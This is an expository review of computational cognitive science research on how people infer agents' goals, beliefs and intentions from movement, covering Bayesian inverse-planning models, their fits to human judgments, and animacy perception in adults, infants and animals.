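The winning model's best β also changes, from 2.0 in the first experiment to 0.5 in the second and 5.0 in the third. Each unit of extra cost makes a path about 1.6 times less likely at β = 0.5, 7 times at 2.0 and 150 times at 5.0. M2's best γ rises from 0.25 in the first experiment to 0.65 in the second. Because the new goal is drawn from three letters, including the current one, the chance of a real change of goal at any step rises from 0.17 to 0.43.

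Baker and colleagues suggest several causes. They had told the second group that scientists did not know how the aliens chose their destinations, which may have led participants to expect the aliens to behave more noisily. Judging in hindsight may also have been harder, making participants less sure of their answers. In the third experiment, the paths were straighter, and M3 could account for the detours without treating them as noise.

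Under the first explanation, β describes what participants believe about the alien, while under the second it partly describes how confident they are in their own ratings. The fits can't separate the two. β also didn't fall from the first experiment to the second for every model, since H fits best at 2.5 in both.

The fits do not depend much on the exact value of β, which is the main reply to worries about it. Baker tried ten values of β, from 0.5 to 5, combined with twenty values of γ or κ. In the first experiment, M2's correlation was above 0.9 at every setting. In the third, M3 fits well at any β of 2.0 or more, so the figure of 5.0 is weak evidence of how reliable the participants thought the alien was. That figure is also the largest value Baker tried, so a larger one might have done as well or better. The 0.5 from the second experiment is the smallest value Baker tried, but the 2007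 report went down to 0.25 and found no better fit there.

The correlations in the 2007 report can be used to compare the models with β and γ held the same across the first two experiments. With β at 1.5 and γ at 0.75 (by the later definition), the changing-goal model, M2, reaches 0.96 in the first experiment and 0.93 in the second. H, also with β at 1.5, reaches 0.96 and 0.92. Other shared settings give M2 about the same total. These figures are not cross-validated, but they suggest that M2's overall lead over H comes largely from setting its parameters separately for each task. H would still be wrong at the tenth and eleventh steps at any value of β, because it has no memory.

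### What a high correlation leaves out

Correlation ignores the scale of the answers. Suppose a model always gave 0.9 to the letter it rated most likely and 0.05 to each of the others, while participants gave 0.5 to the same letter and 0.25 to each of the others. The correlation would be perfect, although the participants' answers expressed much less certainty than the model's. For a selection of films, Baker and colleagues plot M2's predictions and the participants' ratings on the same scale from 0 to 1, and the two are close. A mismatch as large as the one in this example would have been visible in those plots.

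In the third experiment, M3 gave the odds of one path against the other, while participants answered on a scale from 1 to 9. To compare them, Baker took the logarithm of each of the model's odds, measured how far it lay above or below the average for all trials, and mapped the results onto the participants' scale. Multiplying all of M3's odds by 100 would therefore not have changed the correlation. This is why, as Baker notes, the prior probability of a subgoal, κ, made little difference to the fit over most of its range. The experiment measures what makes people more or less inclined to infer a subgoal, but hardly constrains their baseline inclination to do so.

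Averaging hides differences between people. An average rating that puts A at twice the probability of B could come from 16 participants who all favor A by two to one, or from a group in which two-thirds are sure of A and one-third are sure of B. The model fits the average equally well in both cases, but it describes the individual participants only in the first. All the participants came from one university's subject pool, and they may be better than most people at finding shortest paths on a grid.

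A close fit doesn't show how people reach their judgments, either. Viewers might be using their own planning to simulate the dot, but Baker notes that his results would also fit another mechanism, in which viewers have learned from long experience how people and animals move around obstacles and apply those patterns to the film without planning anything. Learned patterns should give weak and uncertain predictions in unfamiliar settings, whereas a planning model can handle a new layout. The maze is a poor place to test for this difference because, as Baker and colleagues suggest, people may be especially good at navigating and at judging how others navigate, since our ancestors' survival depended on both.

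### Aliens with labelled goals

Before the first experiment, Baker and colleagues told participants that scientists had collected videos of an intelligent alien species, each showing a different alien moving towards a different goal. They also said the aliens could pass through gaps but not walls. Participants in the second experiment heard that the aliens generally moved towards the places labelled with letters. Those in the third heard that the aliens were intelligent and that each set of videos followed a single alien.

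Participants therefore knew that the dot had a goal, and in the first two experiments they also had the complete list of candidates. They could not answer that the dot had no goal or was heading for an unmarked place. A participant who thought a path looked aimless could only spread her ratings over A, B and C, and the researchers rescaled all ratings to add up to one. M1, M2, M3 and H had the same restriction, since their possible final goals were also the three letters. The high correlations in those experiments measure how closely the models matched the way people divide their confidence among three given goals.

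The third experiment was a little less constrained. M3 could place a goal or a subgoal on any square, and no mark showed participants where the alien might stop on the way. But participants compared two paths that both ended at the triangle, one of which ran through the possible stopping point. They had to judge whether a particular detour would happen again, which is easier than working out the alien's goal from scratch.

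Participants might have assumed most of what the cover story told them anyway. Baker and colleagues cite earlier research in which adults described moving shapes in terms of minds even when told not to. Their own experiments can't test this, because every participant heard the story. Even without the story, the films could not have tested it, because the researchers made each one by picking a goal for the dot and then drawing a path to it. None of the 99 films in the first experiment showed a dot moving without a goal.

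## Does the fit hold when agents have false beliefs, make mistakes or pursue less simple goals?

The agents in the 2009 maze experiments knew the whole room, were alone in it, and made only small random mistakes. Later studies removed these simplifications. Each changed the model of planning that observers are assumed to use, but kept Bayes' rule for inferring mental states from actions.

### An agent who can't see round the corner

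Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed people scenes like this one. A student leaves his office to buy lunch from a Korean, Lebanese or Mexican food truck. The campus has only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and Lebanese food least. They attribute to him the goal of reaching the Mexican truck, which he had expected to find behind the building but which is absent from the scene.

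The maze models could not give that answer, because their planner always knows where everything is. Baker and colleagues therefore used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent acts on a belief about the state instead of on the state itself. The student's belief is a set of probabilities for what stands in the far spot. He sees whatever lies in his line of sight and revises his belief by Bayes' rule. He then picks each step with a softmax policy that weighs how much he likes each truck against a small cost of walking. For a single step, in a scene that the viewer can see in full, the viewer's inference is

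P(beliefs, desires, percepts | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percepts, old belief) × P(percepts | scene) × P(old belief, desires),

where the percepts are what the student sees.

Because the rule covers beliefs and desires together, evidence about one changes what we infer about the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the student is equally likely to prefer any of the three trucks, and equally likely to expect the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing in the far spot. He goes round the building with probability 0.9 if he expects his favourite there and 0.1 if he doesn't. If he goes round, the probability that the Mexican truck is his favourite is 0.44, and so is the probability that he expected to find it there.

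Now he sees the Lebanese truck. Suppose he turns back with probability 0.1 if Lebanese is his favourite, 0.9 if Korean is, and 0.5 if Mexican is, because in that case it depends on his second choice. If he turns back, the probabilities of his favourite become 0.59 for Mexican, 0.29 for Korean and 0.12 for Lebanese. The probability that he had expected the Mexican truck also rises to 0.59, although that expectation no longer affected what he did once he could see the spot. It rises because turning back is evidence about what he wanted, and what he wanted helps to explain why he went round.

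In the first experiment, 16 people from the MIT subject pool rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed about the far spot before he set out. Baker and colleagues analysed 73 scenarios that differed in the trucks, the building, the starting place and the path. The display marked the area the student could see.

The second experiment reversed the problem by telling 176 participants, recruited online, the agent's tastes but not where three food carts stood. He preferred the Afghani cart to the Burmese and the Burmese to the Colombian, and the Afghani and Burmese carts could each be open or closed. When he checked the north spot, went on to the west spot and came back to the north, people inferred that the Burmese cart was in the north, the Afghani in the west and the Colombian in the east. The Afghani cart must have been closed, or he would have stayed there.

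The researchers compared the full model with three rivals. In one, the agent knows where everything is. In another, walking takes no effort. The third does no planning and predicts the ratings directly from the agent's movements towards each truck or spot, with weights fitted to the participants' answers. The table gives each model's correlation with the average ratings.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
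|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

These figures come from repeatedly fitting the parameters on some scenarios and testing them on others. This is stricter than the 2009 procedure, which could use ratings of the same film for both fitting and testing. The test ratings still come from the same people as the ratings used for fitting.

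The first two rivals fail on beliefs. One assumes the student knows everything, so he cannot expect a truck that isn't there. The other assumes walking takes no effort, so a trip round the building is little evidence of what he hoped to find, because he loses nothing by looking.

The motion-cue model is a more serious rival because it matches the full model on belief ratings. Baker and colleagues reply that its predictions fall into two clusters with little variation within either, so it misses finer differences between cases. They also had to fit it separately to each experiment, with 10 weights in the first and 48 in the second. These are fair replies, but the belief ratings alone give no reason to prefer inverse planning. The case for it is that the same assumptions also account for judgments about desires and hidden carts. Even for the carts, the motion-cue model's estimate is imprecise,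 with a 95 per cent interval from 0.10 to 0.83, against 0.86 to 0.94 for the full model.

The model fits the desire ratings better than the belief ratings, partly because the desire ratings are easier to fit. The 73 scenarios fall into seven types, such as "goes straight to the near truck" or "checks the far spot and comes back", and participants' desire ratings hardly varied within a type. Replacing each of the model's predictions with the average for its type raises the correlation with desire ratings from 0.91 to 0.95. After controlling for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios have no detectable correlation with the desire ratings (the partial correlation is 0.07, with an interval that includes zero).

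Belief ratings depended on the layout of the individual scene, and the model captures some of that dependence, with a partial correlation of 0.28. It also correctly predicts that beliefs vary more within a type than desires do. The lower figure for beliefs therefore comes from a more demanding test, in which the model had to match participants' responses to small differences in geometry.

### Helping and hindering

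A person can also have a goal about someone else's goal. *Help or Hinder*, by Ullman, Baker and colleagues, put two agents into a maze with a flower and a tree. The small agent wanted to reach one of them, and its moves failed about 40 per cent of the time. The large agent could push the small one and, in half of the scenarios, a boulder. Its goal was either to reach the flower or the tree itself, or to help or hinder the small agent.

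The model defines helping without listing any helpful actions. The large agent's reward is

ρ × (the small agent's expected reward) − (the cost of the large agent's own action).

The large agent is a helper if ρ is positive and a hinderer if ρ is negative, and the size of ρ sets how much it cares about helping or hindering compared with its own effort. The large agent's planner must model the small agent's planning to work out the expected reward. Pushing the small agent towards the flower, clearing a boulder out of its way and stepping aside can all count as helping, depending on where the agents are. The viewer doesn't know the small agent's goal either, so the model sums over the possible goals.

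Twenty adults watched 96 films, which showed each of 24 scenarios cut off at three points and then in full. After each film, they chose one of the four goals for the large agent and rated their confidence. Ullman and colleagues compared inverse planning with a regression on ten visual cues, such as how far the large agent had just moved and its distance from the flower, the tree and the small agent.

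| Goal attributed to the large agent | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| All goals | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The cue model did better than inverse planning on the flower and tree goals. When an agent just wants to reach an object, its distance from the object and whether that distance is shrinking are strong clues to its goal, as the heading heuristic's good results in the 2009 mazes would suggest. The two models were equally good at telling social goals from object goals (0.84 each). The cue model did poorly at telling helping from hindering, with a correlation of 0.44 against 0.73 for inverse planning. In many films where participants were sure the agent was helping or sure it was hindering, the cue model gave the two goals roughly equal probability.

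The cue model's good results are partly due to overfitting, because Ullman and colleagues fitted it to the participants' average judgments. When they fitted it only on scenarios without a boulder and tested it on scenarios with one, its correlation fell to 0.42, and in the reverse test it fell to 0.36. Its cues included the small agent's distance from the flower and the tree but not whether that distance was changing, which seems relevant. More cues might have helped it distinguish helping from hindering, though it would still have needed fitting to each kind of maze. The inverse planning model was also partly fitted to the data. Ullman and colleagues took β = 2 from earlier work, but they averaged over ranges of the reward parameters chosen for their good fit.

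Inverse planning agreed with people most closely at the end of the films. After all 16 frames, its correlation with participants' judgments was 0.97, and it gave the highest probability to the same goal as they did in 23 of the 24 scenarios. One of the earlier disagreements came in a scenario where the small agent is already at the entrance to the room with the flower when the large agent comes up from below, pushes it one step closer and then goes off to the tree. People saw that push as strong evidence of helping, but it was not strong evidence in the model, because the small agent was already so close that a helper had little reason to push it. Participants seem to have treated the push as helpful whether or not it made much difference. Ullman and colleagues also note that an agent in their model helps only if the other has some chance of succeeding, whereas people often help with causes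 they think are nearly hopeless.

### Mistakes that last longer than a step

A softmax planner plans all the way to the goal, and each of its steps has a separate chance of going wrong. People also make mistakes in planning, when they think a little way ahead, act, and find that they have overlooked something. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, compare someone who takes one step out of the house and turns back for her keys with someone who walks all the way to the bus stop before turning back. An observer would probably call the first a slip and the second a failure to plan.

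Slips and bad plans lead to different goal attributions because each slip explains only one wrong step, while a single bad plan can explain many. Suppose a slip happens at one step in twenty. Ten independent slips in a row then have a probability of about one in ten trillion. A single failure to think of the keys, with a probability of, say, one in ten, explains all ten steps. An observer who allows only for slips has to conclude that the woman meant to leave without her keys, while one who allows for bad plans can still believe that she wanted them.

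Alanqary and colleagues model an agent that plans with a limited search budget. It searches forward from its current state, favoring states for which the effort so far plus a rough estimate of the effort remaining is low. The search stops when it reaches the goal or uses up the budget, which varies at random. The agent carries out this partial plan, then searches again. The model also includes occasional slips, in which the agent takes a random action instead of the planned one, and temporary confusion about the goal. This confusion differs from the goal changes in M2, the maze model in which the dot can switch destination, because here the original goal stays fixed and the agent returns to it.

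The first experiment used a maze with three gems, some behind locked doors, and single-use keys. The planner ignores the doors when it roughly estimates how far it is from its goal, so it can overlook the need for a key. In one of the 16 films, the agent uses a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem instead of first collecting two other keys, and gets stuck at the second door. As soon as the first door opened, the 18 participants included in the analysis concluded that the agent wanted the red gem, although it could no longer reach it. The limited planner produced the same inference.

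A softmax model instead lowered the probability of the red gem at that moment and raised the probability of the yellow one, the only gem the agent could still reach without a key. A softmax planner that wanted the red gem would have foreseen the second door, so opening the first one is strong evidence against red. The best-fitting value of the parameter that corresponds to β was 0.125, the smallest value Alanqary and colleagues tried. At that setting an extra step makes an action only about 1.13 times less likely, so the planner is close to random. The model still inferred the wrong gem, although near-random planning may be the only way a softmax model can accommodate such blunders.

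In the second experiment, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it stacked "paer", the 27 participants judged that it was trying to spell "pear". The softmax model rated "reap" more likely because it was fewer moves away. The limited planner handles the misspelling by including goal confusion, in which the agent aims for a random reordering of its word.

Across all the films, the full model's correlation with average judgments was 0.87 for the gems and 0.86 for the words, the highest of the models compared in both cases. But for slips in the gem maze, softmax and a version with slips but no planning limits did slightly better. In the word task, some of the simpler models slightly outperformed the full model on both slips and planning mistakes. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that random noise can explain the planning mistakes in that task because the agent had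 to undo only one or two moves. Modelling limits on planning is worth the extra complexity when a mistake lasts many moves or cannot be undone.

The method limits what we can conclude from these figures. Participants ticked the goals they thought most likely, and the researchers turned the ticks into equal probabilities, so participants could not report being, for example, 70 per cent sure of red. They also earned money for putting probability on the true goal, which rewarded them for guessing what the researchers had in mind. The researchers fitted the parameters to the same judgments they used to evaluate the fit, although they found that the full model's advantage held across most parameter settings.

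Participants could allow for an agent's mistake when inferring its goal, even if they did not notice the mistake. At the end of the experiment, Alanqary and colleagues asked them whether the agent had made a mistake in each of the last two films they had watched. When it had, participants noticed 81 per cent of the time in the gem maze and 70 per cent in the word task. They correctly identified slips in the word task only 20 per cent of the time, but their goal judgments were still sensible.

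### Agents with bodies

All the agents so far are points or simple shapes on a flat surface. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, by Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), gives the agent hands or legs and puts it among three-dimensional blocks that can fall. Their model, the Generative Embodied Agent (GenEA), plans at three levels. The first chooses actions such as picking up a block or jumping to a platform, the second works out the movements of the limbs, with some imprecision, and the third simulates gravity and collisions. The probability of a plan, given a goal, is proportional to

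exp(−κ × cost),

where the cost is the kinetic energy of the movements and κ plays the part of β. Unlike the softmax policies in the mazes, this formula scores whole plans instead of single steps.

The physics matters because an efficient plan may use gravity to move some of the blocks. In one trial, pulling out a red block makes the blocks it supports fall into their final positions. A planner without the third level cannot represent that shortcut, so it would be less likely to start with the red block.

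Sixty people took part in the first experiment. In some trials they saw an agent's first action and chose between two arrangements of blocks it might be aiming for. In others they saw the final arrangement and chose between two possible first actions. GenEA's correlation with their average preferences was 0.88. This is often the headline figure, but it pools judgments about goals and actions, and it comes from 17 distinct trials, only nine of which were about goals. The remaining trials repeated the same arrangements in other colours. However, Shah and colleagues measured how strongly people and the model favoured the answer that most people chose, so merely agreeing on the right answer could not inflate the correlation.

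In a second experiment, people judged whether an agent had used one hand or two to rearrange some blocks, and the correlation was 0.93. In a third, they rated how hard it would be to cross a row of platforms, and the correlation was 0.91. People rated wooden platforms as harder to cross than stone ones, presumably because lighter platforms topple more easily. GenEA reproduced this difference, but the planner without physics did not. These tasks show that a planning model can predict judgments other than goal attributions, but they don't add evidence about how people attribute goals.

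Shah and colleagues compared GenEA with the planner without physics, simple measures such as how far the blocks had moved or how stable they were, and ChatGPT 5.0, a general model that takes images and text. GenEA fitted people's judgments better than all of them in each experiment. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so GenEA's advantage over a learned model is the least likely of these results to last. GenEA also correctly predicted that people would answer faster when the evidence for one option was stronger, but in the task about hands the planner without physics explained response times equally well.

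### Recent work that tests something other than goal ratings

In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) studied how people use the goals they infer. In their game, a player has to fetch a treasure chest, which may be behind a coloured barrier. To pass the barrier she needs an amulet from one of several wizards. She doesn't know which wizard has it, but another player does. On each turn she can move or, for a smaller penalty, watch the other player take one step. Watching helps only if he is going somewhere informative, so she has to infer his goal as she watches.

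A model that infers the other player's goal and weighs the value of watching against the cost of searching alone had a correlation of 0.83 with how long people watched across 54 game levels. Versions without the goal inference or the weighing of costs fitted poorly. On one map, people watched for 2.86 steps on average and the model for about 3. When the researchers added two wizards to the map, people and the model both watched for about 7 steps. People generally watched a little longer than the model, and Ying and colleagues suggest they wanted another step or two in case the other player's last move had been a mistake.

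They also measured how well the participants predicted one another by splitting them into two halves, whose averages correlated at 0.8. The model's 0.83 could still be below the highest possible correlation, because averages over everyone are steadier than averages over half the people. If 0.8 is the plain correlation between halves, a perfect model could reach about 0.94. The studies of trucks, helping and mistakes give no such figure, which makes it hard to tell whether their models missed something systematic or only the noise in people's ratings.

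Other recent work uses inverse planning to find the right answer, with human performance as a comparison. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) tested their system on questions about videos of a person searching a simulated home. The answer depends on what the person wants and where she thinks it is. The system uses a language model, rather than a planner on a grid, to estimate how probable each action would be under a given goal and belief. To compare two hypotheses, it divides each action's probability under one by its probability under the other, then sums the logarithms of these ratios. To improve a large language model's estimates without retraining it, the researchers trained a small model on simulated household activity and used the resulting change in its estimates to adjust the large model's.

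The system answered 81.3 per cent of the questions correctly, 4.6 points more than the best previous method, while people scored 93.0 per cent. These rates of correct answers are weak evidence of whether the system reasons or errs as people do. If its errors fell on different questions from a typical person's, both would be right on only about 74 per cent of the questions. A score of 100 per cent would also have made it a worse model of people, who got some of the questions wrong. The models of people in the earlier experiments are meant to reproduce people's mistakes as well as their correct answers.

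A third line of work infers properties of the planner instead of the goal. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, by Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), describes recent attempts to infer limits on planning from behaviour, including attention-aware inverse planning, a 2025 method that estimates biases in what a person attends to. Dubey and colleagues ask which task would best reveal such limits. They use a standard laboratory task in which a person clicks on nodes of a branching tree to reveal rewards, at a small cost per click, before choosing a path through it. A planner's behaviour depends on how many steps ahead it looks and how many rewards it can remember.

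With simulated planners that looked one, two or three steps ahead, inference from a tree two levels deep picked the right planner a third of the time, which is chance. With a tree six levels deep, it was right 72 per cent of the time. No tree was best for every purpose, because a deep tree takes more clicks and the most informative tree on average did not always identify a particular planner most reliably. In the main comparison, the rule of choosing the largest tree ranked the candidates as well as the researchers' learned method did. The study used no human data, so its results show which tasks could distinguish between planners if people behaved like the simulated ones.

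The same reasoning applies to an observer's assumptions. At the fork in the wall described earlier, she should be almost certain of A at any β above 1, so her answer there could not show whether she assumes a β of 2 or 5. If the gap were closed, her answer would give no information about β. More rooms of either kind would add cases where the model and the observer agree, but would not show which planner she assumes.

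### Where the fit weakens

The fit does not consistently get worse as agents become more complicated. The overall correlations for beliefs, helping, planning mistakes and embodied goals lie between 0.78 and 0.88, and the models fit judgments about helping better than judgments about walking to a tree. Finer comparisons would mean little, because one study asked for seven-point ratings, another for a forced choice and a third for ticks, and the correlations were calculated over anywhere from 17 to more than 200 averaged answers.

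Simpler models do best when the visible movement makes the answer clear, as with a walk towards a tree or a slip that the agent corrects at once. Inverse planning does better than they do when the explanation involves something the viewer cannot see in the movement, such as a missing truck or another agent's goal. In those cases, its answers also depend most on its particular assumptions. The assumption that helpers save effort gave the wrong result when the helpful push had little effect, as did the assumption of full foresight when the agent wasted its key.

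Each repair has been specific to its case. The limited planner needed a distance estimate that ignores doors for the gem task and a letter-scrambling rule for the word task. It also assumes that the agent and the observer have the same beliefs about the world, so it cannot describe the student with a false belief about the trucks. The food-truck model allows false beliefs, but its agent plans with full foresight given those beliefs. The helping model assumes that everyone knows the maze. None of these studies tested one model, with one set of parameters, on all of these judgments. Even within the food-truck study, the best-fitting β was 2.5 for the first experiment and 1.5 for the second.

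As in the 2009 experiments, participants judged only possibilities that the researchers had listed, and the models started with the same short lists, usually with each possibility equally likely. Alanqary and colleagues say that they leave aside how people come up with the possible goals.

The paths also come from a limited range. Baker and colleagues combined trucks, buildings, starting places and paths to produce 78 scenarios, but left five out of their analysis because no rational agent would have behaved as the student did in them. In those five, viewers would have had the most reason to doubt that the student was pursuing any of the trucks.

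## How do people decide whether something has a goal at all?

Participants in the maze experiments did not have to decide whether the dots had goals, because the researchers had told them the dots were intelligent aliens. In *A Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel let some viewers decide for themselves. Their film, about two and a half minutes long, shows a large cardboard triangle, a small one and a cardboard disc moving around a rectangle with a section that opens and closes like a door. According to Gordon and Hobbs (2017), 114 undergraduates at Smith College watched it in three groups. Heider and Simmel asked one group to write down what happened and another to interpret the movements as the actions of persons.

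Most of the 34 viewers given the open instruction described the shapes as animate characters. According to Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism*, nearly all of these viewers wrote about people, and two wrote about birds.

People evidently see characters in moving cardboard shapes unprompted. But it is hard to learn how people decide whether something has a goal when nearly everyone gave the same kind of answer to a single film. It is also unclear how literally viewers meant their descriptions. Heider and Simmel use a few "anthropomorphic" words in their own summary of the film because, as they explain in *A Study of Apparent Behavior*, a purely geometrical description would be too complicated and too difficult to understand. A viewer who wrote that one triangle was chasing another may have chosen her words for the same reason.

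### What a rational answer would look like

Baker and colleagues sketch a model of the decision with two levels. The upper level chooses among three kinds of explanation for a motion: an intentional agent, an animate being that is not acting intentionally, and an inanimate object. The lower level chooses a specific explanation of that kind, such as "it is heading for A". A kind of explanation scores well if its specific explanations, averaged together, make the motion probable:

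P(motion | kind) = Σ P(motion | explanation) × P(explanation | kind).

Bayes' rule then combines this score with the viewer's prior for each kind, just as it combines likelihoods and priors for goals in the maze models.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dot makes ten moves on the grid. If it is intentional, it is equally likely to be heading for A, B or C. It takes the best step toward its goal with probability 0.6 and each of the other eight possible moves with probability 0.05. If it is inanimate, its first move is random, and after that it repeats its last move with probability 0.95. If it is animate but has no goal, it repeats its last move with probability 0.5. In both of these cases, when the dot doesn't repeat its last move, it picks one of the other eight at random. With equal priors for the three kinds of dot, the posteriors for three paths are as follows.

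| Path | Intentional | Animate | Inanimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across an open floor to A | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.97 |
| Shortest way round a wall to A, with two turns | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Wandering, with six turns and two steps that suit each letter | 0.02 | 0.98 | below 0.001 |

The model classifies the dot that goes straight to A as a sliding object, even though an efficient agent heading for A would take the same path. A sliding object would almost always move in a straight line, whereas an intentional dot could have gone to B or C, or taken a poor step on the way, so the straight path is strong evidence for a sliding object. The wall changes the answer because a sliding object would be unlikely to turn where the shortest path turns.

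The prior also matters. If the viewer initially considers intention a thousand times more likely than either alternative, the posterior probability of intention for the straight path is 0.97. A cover story about aliens could easily create such a prior. Baker and colleagues expect real judgments to depend both on how a thing moves and on what the observer expects from its appearance or description.

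In 2009 they described this model as ongoing work. The hierarchical calculation they reported chooses only among M1, M2, M3 and H, all of which assume a goal. Baker's thesis, three years later, presents experiments on goals, on beliefs together with desires, and on chasing and fleeing, but none of them tests the three-way choice.

*Mental inference* describes a related model that its authors did build and test. It treats the attribution of a mind as Bayesian inference over a set of models, each of which could have generated the behaviour. Participants watched short videos in the style of Heider and Simmel's and, after a few seconds, accurately inferred what the agent's mind could represent. This is the same kind of inference as in the upper level of the 2009 proposal, but participants were judging what kind of mind the agent had, not whether a moving thing was an agent or an object.

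### Motion that looks alive

In *Chasing perception in domestic cats and dogs*, Abdai, Uccheddu and colleagues (2022) note that a single geometric figure on a screen can look alive if it changes speed and direction at the same time with no visible cause. Newborn babies and newly hatched chicks also respond to such movement, which has led researchers to suggest that the perceptual mechanism is ancient and shared at least among vertebrates.

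The response fits the hierarchical model well enough, since objects rarely change course unless something touches them. But a newly hatched chick has had little chance to learn how objects and animals move. If it has a built-in detector for sudden changes, it could get roughly the right answer without comparing alternatives.

The impression that something is alive is separate from the impression that it has a goal. *Perceiving animacy from kinematics*, a review, describes an experiment with moving letters designed to look like one animal searching for another. Viewers' impressions of intention depended on the direction and speed of the target's motion and on how closely the movement was oriented to a goal. The researchers concluded that the impression of animacy may depend on the impression of intention and on how much the searcher and its target interacted.

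According to the review, ratings of this kind are hard to interpret because a viewer who rates a shape as intentional may be reporting what she sees at a glance, or she may be reasoning that a thing that moves like that probably wants something. Researchers have therefore turned to tasks that measure how well viewers can find a chase among other moving shapes.

One cue in these tasks is the direction the chaser faces. *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)* describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which dart-shaped "wolves" chased a dot called the "sheep". Viewers found the chase quickly when the wolf pointed at the sheep, but performed drastically worse when it did not. Randomly moving darts also seemed to interact with the dot when they pointed at it, which the researchers called the wolfpack effect.

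Viewers also see a chase when the chaser's path is not quite the shortest, much as a softmax policy allows for some bad steps, but this tolerance has limits. In *Intact animacy perception during chase detection in ASD*, which compared people with and without autism, how closely the chaser kept to its target strongly affected how well people detected the chase. Adding a conspicuous social cue improved their performance, but a less conspicuous, non-social cue did not.

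The wolfpack effect is hard to explain with the inverse planning in the maze models. Those models infer goals from movements, so a dart moving at random gives them no evidence of a goal, whichever way it points. Facing something could also count as an action, since an agent tracking a target has reason to look at it. A model in which the agent chooses its orientation as well as its steps might reproduce some of the effect, but its proponents would also have to explain why the random movement does not count more heavily against a goal.

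A cue can also affect ratings without affecting detection. *Implied object direction from eye location enhances animacy ratings* reports an experiment in which the position of a shape's eyes implied which way it was facing. The eyes raised viewers' ratings of how alive the shape seemed, but did not affect how well they detected chases. For this cue, a human standard for goal attribution would depend on which task was used to set it.

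In *Goal Ascription for the A-rational*, the philosopher Sam Clarke doubts that people always use rational inference to identify goals. He thinks they identify some goals through fast processes that we cannot consciously access and that are "informationally encapsulated", meaning that they cannot draw on the person's other knowledge. He compares these to the processes involved in perceiving speech. He argues that leading theories of goal attribution, by contrast, seem committed to the view that people identify goals only by something like reasoning to the best explanation.

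Evidence that goal perception is encapsulated, meaning unaffected by what the viewer knows, would count against Baker and colleagues, because the prior in their hierarchical model is supposed to include that knowledge. Evidence that it is fast would not, because they also compare action understanding to vision and describe it as unconscious and effortless. If Clarke is right, viewers who are told that the darts are moving at random should still have the impression of a wolfpack, much as a visual illusion survives an explanation. They might then see a goal but, when asked, say that there wasn't one.

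### Infants and the cost of an action

Infants can't give ratings, so researchers measure how long they look at an event. In the jumping-circle experiments that Gergely, Csibra and colleagues ran in the 1990s, a leap with no barrier in the way surprised only the infants who had earlier seen the circle make the same leap over a barrier.

Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, point out that the infants in their study may not have been thinking about cost. They may instead have had a simple rule that things travel straight when nothing is in the way, or learned during the experiment that this particular shape was efficient or that it always jumped just high enough.

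Liu and Spelke's first experiment kept a barrier in place at the end, so a straight path was never possible. Twenty infants watched a ball jump over barriers 6, 5 and 3 units high, with jumps of 9.5, 8.5 and 6.5 units. The last barrier was only 1 unit high, and the ball cleared it with either a new, low jump of 4.5 units or a familiar jump of 9.5. Infants looked at the high jump for 16.2 seconds on average and at the low one for 11.4, an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations. A rule about straight paths cannot explain the difference, because both paths were curved.

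Infants could have expected the low jump at the end because they had learned a rule about this particular ball, since that jump exceeded the height of the barrier by 3.5 units, as all the earlier jumps had. In another experiment, Liu and Spelke made the barriers fall beyond the goal while the infants were getting used to the ball, so none of its jumps were necessary. When a barrier then stood in the ball's way, infants still expected it to jump efficiently. They could not have learned this from the ball's earlier behavior, which supports Liu and Spelke's view that infants bring to the experiment a general expectation that agents minimize cost.

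The same result is a problem for the idea that infants work out from a thing's behaviour whether it is an agent. Needless leaps are evidence against an efficient planner, so a viewer using the hierarchical model should have become less sure that the ball was one, but the infants' expectation did not change. This may be because the ball had eyes and a smiling mouth, and made a popping sound as it leapt. For infants, the face may have worked like the story about aliens, creating a prior too strong for a few odd jumps to overturn.

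Infants can attribute a goal to something that has no face. Baker and colleagues cite research in which infants interpreted an unfamiliar object's behaviour as directed at a goal because of how it acted, and other research in which its appearance was enough. A model with both a prior and a likelihood predicts both results, but the match is only qualitative. Average looking times show that one event surprised a group of infants more than another, not how probable the infants thought it was that the object had a goal.

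### Plans and habits

An adult may be sure that a man has goals and still doubt that a particular action serves any of them, because he may be acting out of habit. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, tested whether people take this into account. In the theory they draw on, a planner uses a model of the world to predict the outcome of each action, while a habit repeats whatever brought rewards in the past. Planning and habit can therefore lead to different actions when the world changes. In an earlier experiment, experimenters trained rats to press a lever for food, then paired the food with illness. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing, but rats with extensive training continued.

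Gershman and colleagues showed 264 people a map on which an agent took the shorter of two routes between work and home, either twice or eight times. Then a shortcut opened. Most people predicted that the agent would take it, as a planner would: 94 per cent of those who had seen two trips and 86 per cent of those who had seen eight. The researchers then told them that the agent had kept to the old route and asked why. Habit, routine or something similar came up in 43 per cent of the explanations after two trips and 57 per cent after eight.

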